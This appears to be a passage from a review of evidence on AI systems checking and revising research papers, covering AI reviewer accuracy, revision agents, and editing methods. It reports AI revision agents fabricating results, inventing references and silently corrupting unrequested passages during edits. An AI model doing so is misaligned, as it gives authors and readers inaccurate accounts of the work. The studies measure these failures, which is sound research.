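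AI can also find serious errors that authors made themselves. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs from the SPOT collection of corrected and retracted papers. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and the tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on Banach spaces, the single pass accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The errors were already public, so some may have been in the model's training data. The test also doesn't measure false alarms.

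The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing power on the difficult ones and has separate agents review each segment. Another agent then combines their reports and searches the web to remove false findings. Repeating a single review would be much less efficient. If each pass raised ten issues and had a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten independent passes would give the author about 100 issues to check and still have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the error.

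The largest expert assessment of AI reviews is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

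| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues think this limit made the test stricter for the AI, but it could also have helped the models by forcing them to leave out trivial points. Ratings of significance are also partly subjective, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its level of significance only 59.9% of the time.

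AI reviewers are more useful as an addition to human reviewers than as a replacement for all of them. About 26% of the AI criticisms were new, in that no human had made them, and 82% of those were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. Two AI reviewers also duplicated each other in 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two humans, so agreement among AI reviewers is weaker evidence than agreement among humans.

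The AI reviewers in this study could open the papers' code, which can reveal some omissions. For a paper on simulating molecules, one reviewer pointed out that the program solved its central equation without a safeguard against a nearly singular matrix, which can make the calculation fail. The paper didn't mention a safeguard, but only the code could show that there was none.

### Whether AI can carry out the repair

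Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms in that study were wrong, so an author or agent who acted on all of them would sometimes change a correct paper. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* adopted all 40 of their reviewer's findings, 29 fully and 11 in part, though these may have been unusually reliable because the reviewer had rerun the code.

One of the 40 findings led to the removal of a draft's central claim. The agent had claimed that adding embeddings, which represent information as lists of numbers, improved its predictions. But in control tests, scrambled embeddings and different random seeds changed the results just as much as the real embeddings. The correction required little new work, but it left the paper with the negative result mentioned earlier.

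Some agents can also run missing experiments. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of them rejected and five narrowly accepted. The agent could edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the paper over five rounds of review, at a cost of about $65 per paper. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, unsupported claims and unclear writing. But it resolved only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty, which rerunning experiments cannot fix.

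The 85% success rate doesn't measure how often the agent can repair an invalid experiment, because the execution category also includes unclear writing. Vats and colleagues chose papers with working code that could run on a single graphics card, which excludes many repairs that need more computing power. The average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 5.37 to 6.53 when they counted each paper's best revision. Scores from an outside AI reviewer rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15. The system's reviewer reads only the manuscript, so a convincing but invented experiment could also raise a paper's score.

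AI may invent results when it tries to repair a paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues of 12 ICLR papers, in which AI revisions were substantially worse than the final human versions. Some AI revisions introduced incomplete experiments or fabricated results, defects that could be worse than those the revisions were meant to repair.

### What editing does to the rest of a document

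A model can also damage passages that nobody asked it to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage using editing tasks that can be reversed. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in a fresh session. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any meaningful difference is damage.

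Laban and colleagues chained ten such pairs, for 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields of work. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, damaged an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from a few steps, each with a loss of at least ten percentage points, rather than building up steadily. So an author who finds no damage after the first few edits can't assume the next one is safe.

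Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but 59.9% on documents of 10,000 tokens, which is shorter than many research papers.

These figures probably overstate the risk of asking a current model to correct one sentence. Many of the tasks involved reorganising whole documents, where the models did worse than on local changes, and all the models date from March 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months. Giving four of the models tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their scores by about six points on average, but these models still often rewrote whole files, so local edits might still help.

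### Local edits and full rewrites

The best comparison of editing methods is *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), which tested three AI systems on 12 computer science papers. Experts looked for unsafe edits, such as those that silently change a nearby claim or break a cross-reference.

| Method | Edits made | Unsafe edits |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the paper in one pass | 254 | 61 (24.0%) |
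| Let a model judge, revise and decide when to stop | 172 | 19 (11.0%) |
| Restrict each edit to a marked passage and check it first | 161 | 4 (2.5%) |

The free rewrite made about five unsafe edits per paper, and the restricted method made about one for every three papers. The checks mattered as much as the restrictions. On six of the papers, removing the checks raised the restricted method's rate of unsafe edits from 2.9% to 18.1%. Removing its protected list of the paper's central claims raised the rate to 11.2%.

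The restricted system also drops criticisms it classifies as wrong, fixes those that need only a change to the text, and refers the rest, such as those that need a new experiment, to the authors. Experts agreed with 88.7% of these decisions. Most disagreements were about whether the system could safely fix a problem or should leave it to the authors, which is close to the distinction between errors that a targeted edit can correct and errors that invalidate the result.

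Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, reports an even larger advantage for local edits, but much of it comes from the design of the test. The method that rewrote whole sections was a script that always changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" in an unrelated sentence, so its failure in all 192 trials doesn't show how often a real model would make such a change.

In the more informative tests, which used a real model, the model proposed acceptable local edits in 75% of cases, and about 94% of those edits fixed the fault. All the rejected edits came from two kinds of fault where the model tried to delete a line, which the system didn't allow. Yang's program also rejects any number that isn't in the experimental log. This catches made-up numbers, but not numbers copied from the wrong experiment.

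Small edits are also easier for people and models to check. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), AI judges decided whether an edit had preserved the meaning of a passage. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it as part of a broader rewrite and called it minor. For the four models tested, wrong approvals were 23 to 60 percentage points more common in broad rewrites. Giving the judges a checklist reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points.

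AI editors can also correct a number without updating the phrases that depend on it. For example, after the size of a dataset is corrected from 215 documents to 80, the paper may still describe the dataset as "medium-scale" or as having "a few hundred items". *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested five AI editors on artificial papers. They got nearly all the explicit numbers right but updated only 15% to 71% of the phrases that described the number indirectly. An automated search found claims that depend on a number in this way in 37% of 199 recent papers on language processing.

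The safest approach is to make the smallest edit that corrects the error, then search the whole paper for statements that relied on the error. In the worked example, correcting the scores reduced the new method's lead from 3.0 points to 2.2. If the abstract calls the improvement "large", the authors have to decide whether that word is still fair.

### Feedback before submission

Errors are easiest to repair before anyone else has relied on the paper. Google's tool gave authors at STOC 2026 and ICML 2026 one review each, several days to several weeks before the deadline. Besides the corrections to theory described earlier, 31% of the 733 ICML authors who answered the survey said they had run entirely new experiments because of the review. Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, reported that the tool had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm, which he fixed in time.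 Another author learned that the proof of a simple lemma was invalid; the lemma was true, but the paper still needed a correct proof.

More than 90% of respondents at both conferences found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML found it mostly or entirely factual. Authors may think finding one real error is worth the time spent dismissing several false ones, especially since they know the work well enough to recognise a bad criticism. An agent revising the paper without them may not recognise which criticisms are wrong.

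The AI review method used for STOC is designed to remove false criticisms before the author sees them. The model writes a review, checks its findings and revises the review, then repeats the check before producing a final version (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, 2026). *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers and found that AI raised many of the same concerns as the human reviewers, along with some they had not mentioned. Authors can therefore use an AI review to find problems early.

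### What to check first

This evidence supports checking the records and data first, then the main argument, then the other claims, and finally the references. Nobody seems to have tested this order against others, but each step has a reason.

Reviewers should check the records first because they can reveal problems that a reader can't detect in the text, such as experiments that nobody ran and numbers from the wrong run. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences run the authors' code and show reviewers the resulting evidence before they read the authors' account. Reviewers should also list the experiments that the central claim needs and look for a record of each one. If they start from the paper's own list, they will miss anything the authors left out. Automatic tracing can help, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that its recall is about a third, so people have to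 look up the remaining important numbers themselves. If the result depends on data from another paper, such as a trial in a meta-analysis, reviewers should check that source too.

Next, the reviewer should check whether the corrected results support the central claim, because if they don't, there is little point in polishing the rest of the paper. For a theoretical paper with no data, the review starts at this step, with the exact statement of the theorem and then its proof. Using several different models should find more errors than running one model repeatedly, but a person should confirm any serious mathematical objection before the authors rewrite a proof.

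The other claims come third because their wording depends on the first two steps. A corrected number may require narrowing a conclusion in the abstract, and a failed experiment may require cutting a whole paragraph of the discussion. The reviewer should also read the cited sources then, since models that rely on memory miss many citation errors.

The reference check comes last because earlier corrections may add or remove references, and a model editing the text may invent one. An author can also look up the titles at the start, which takes little time and may indicate how carefully to check everything else. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, 8% of Codex's papers, 36% of Claude Code's and 72% of Kimi Code's had references that were invented or had wrong details. For each agent, this share was close to the rate of mismatched results given earlier, but three agents are too few to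 establish a general rule. The early check doesn't replace the last one, which has to cover the exact version being submitted.
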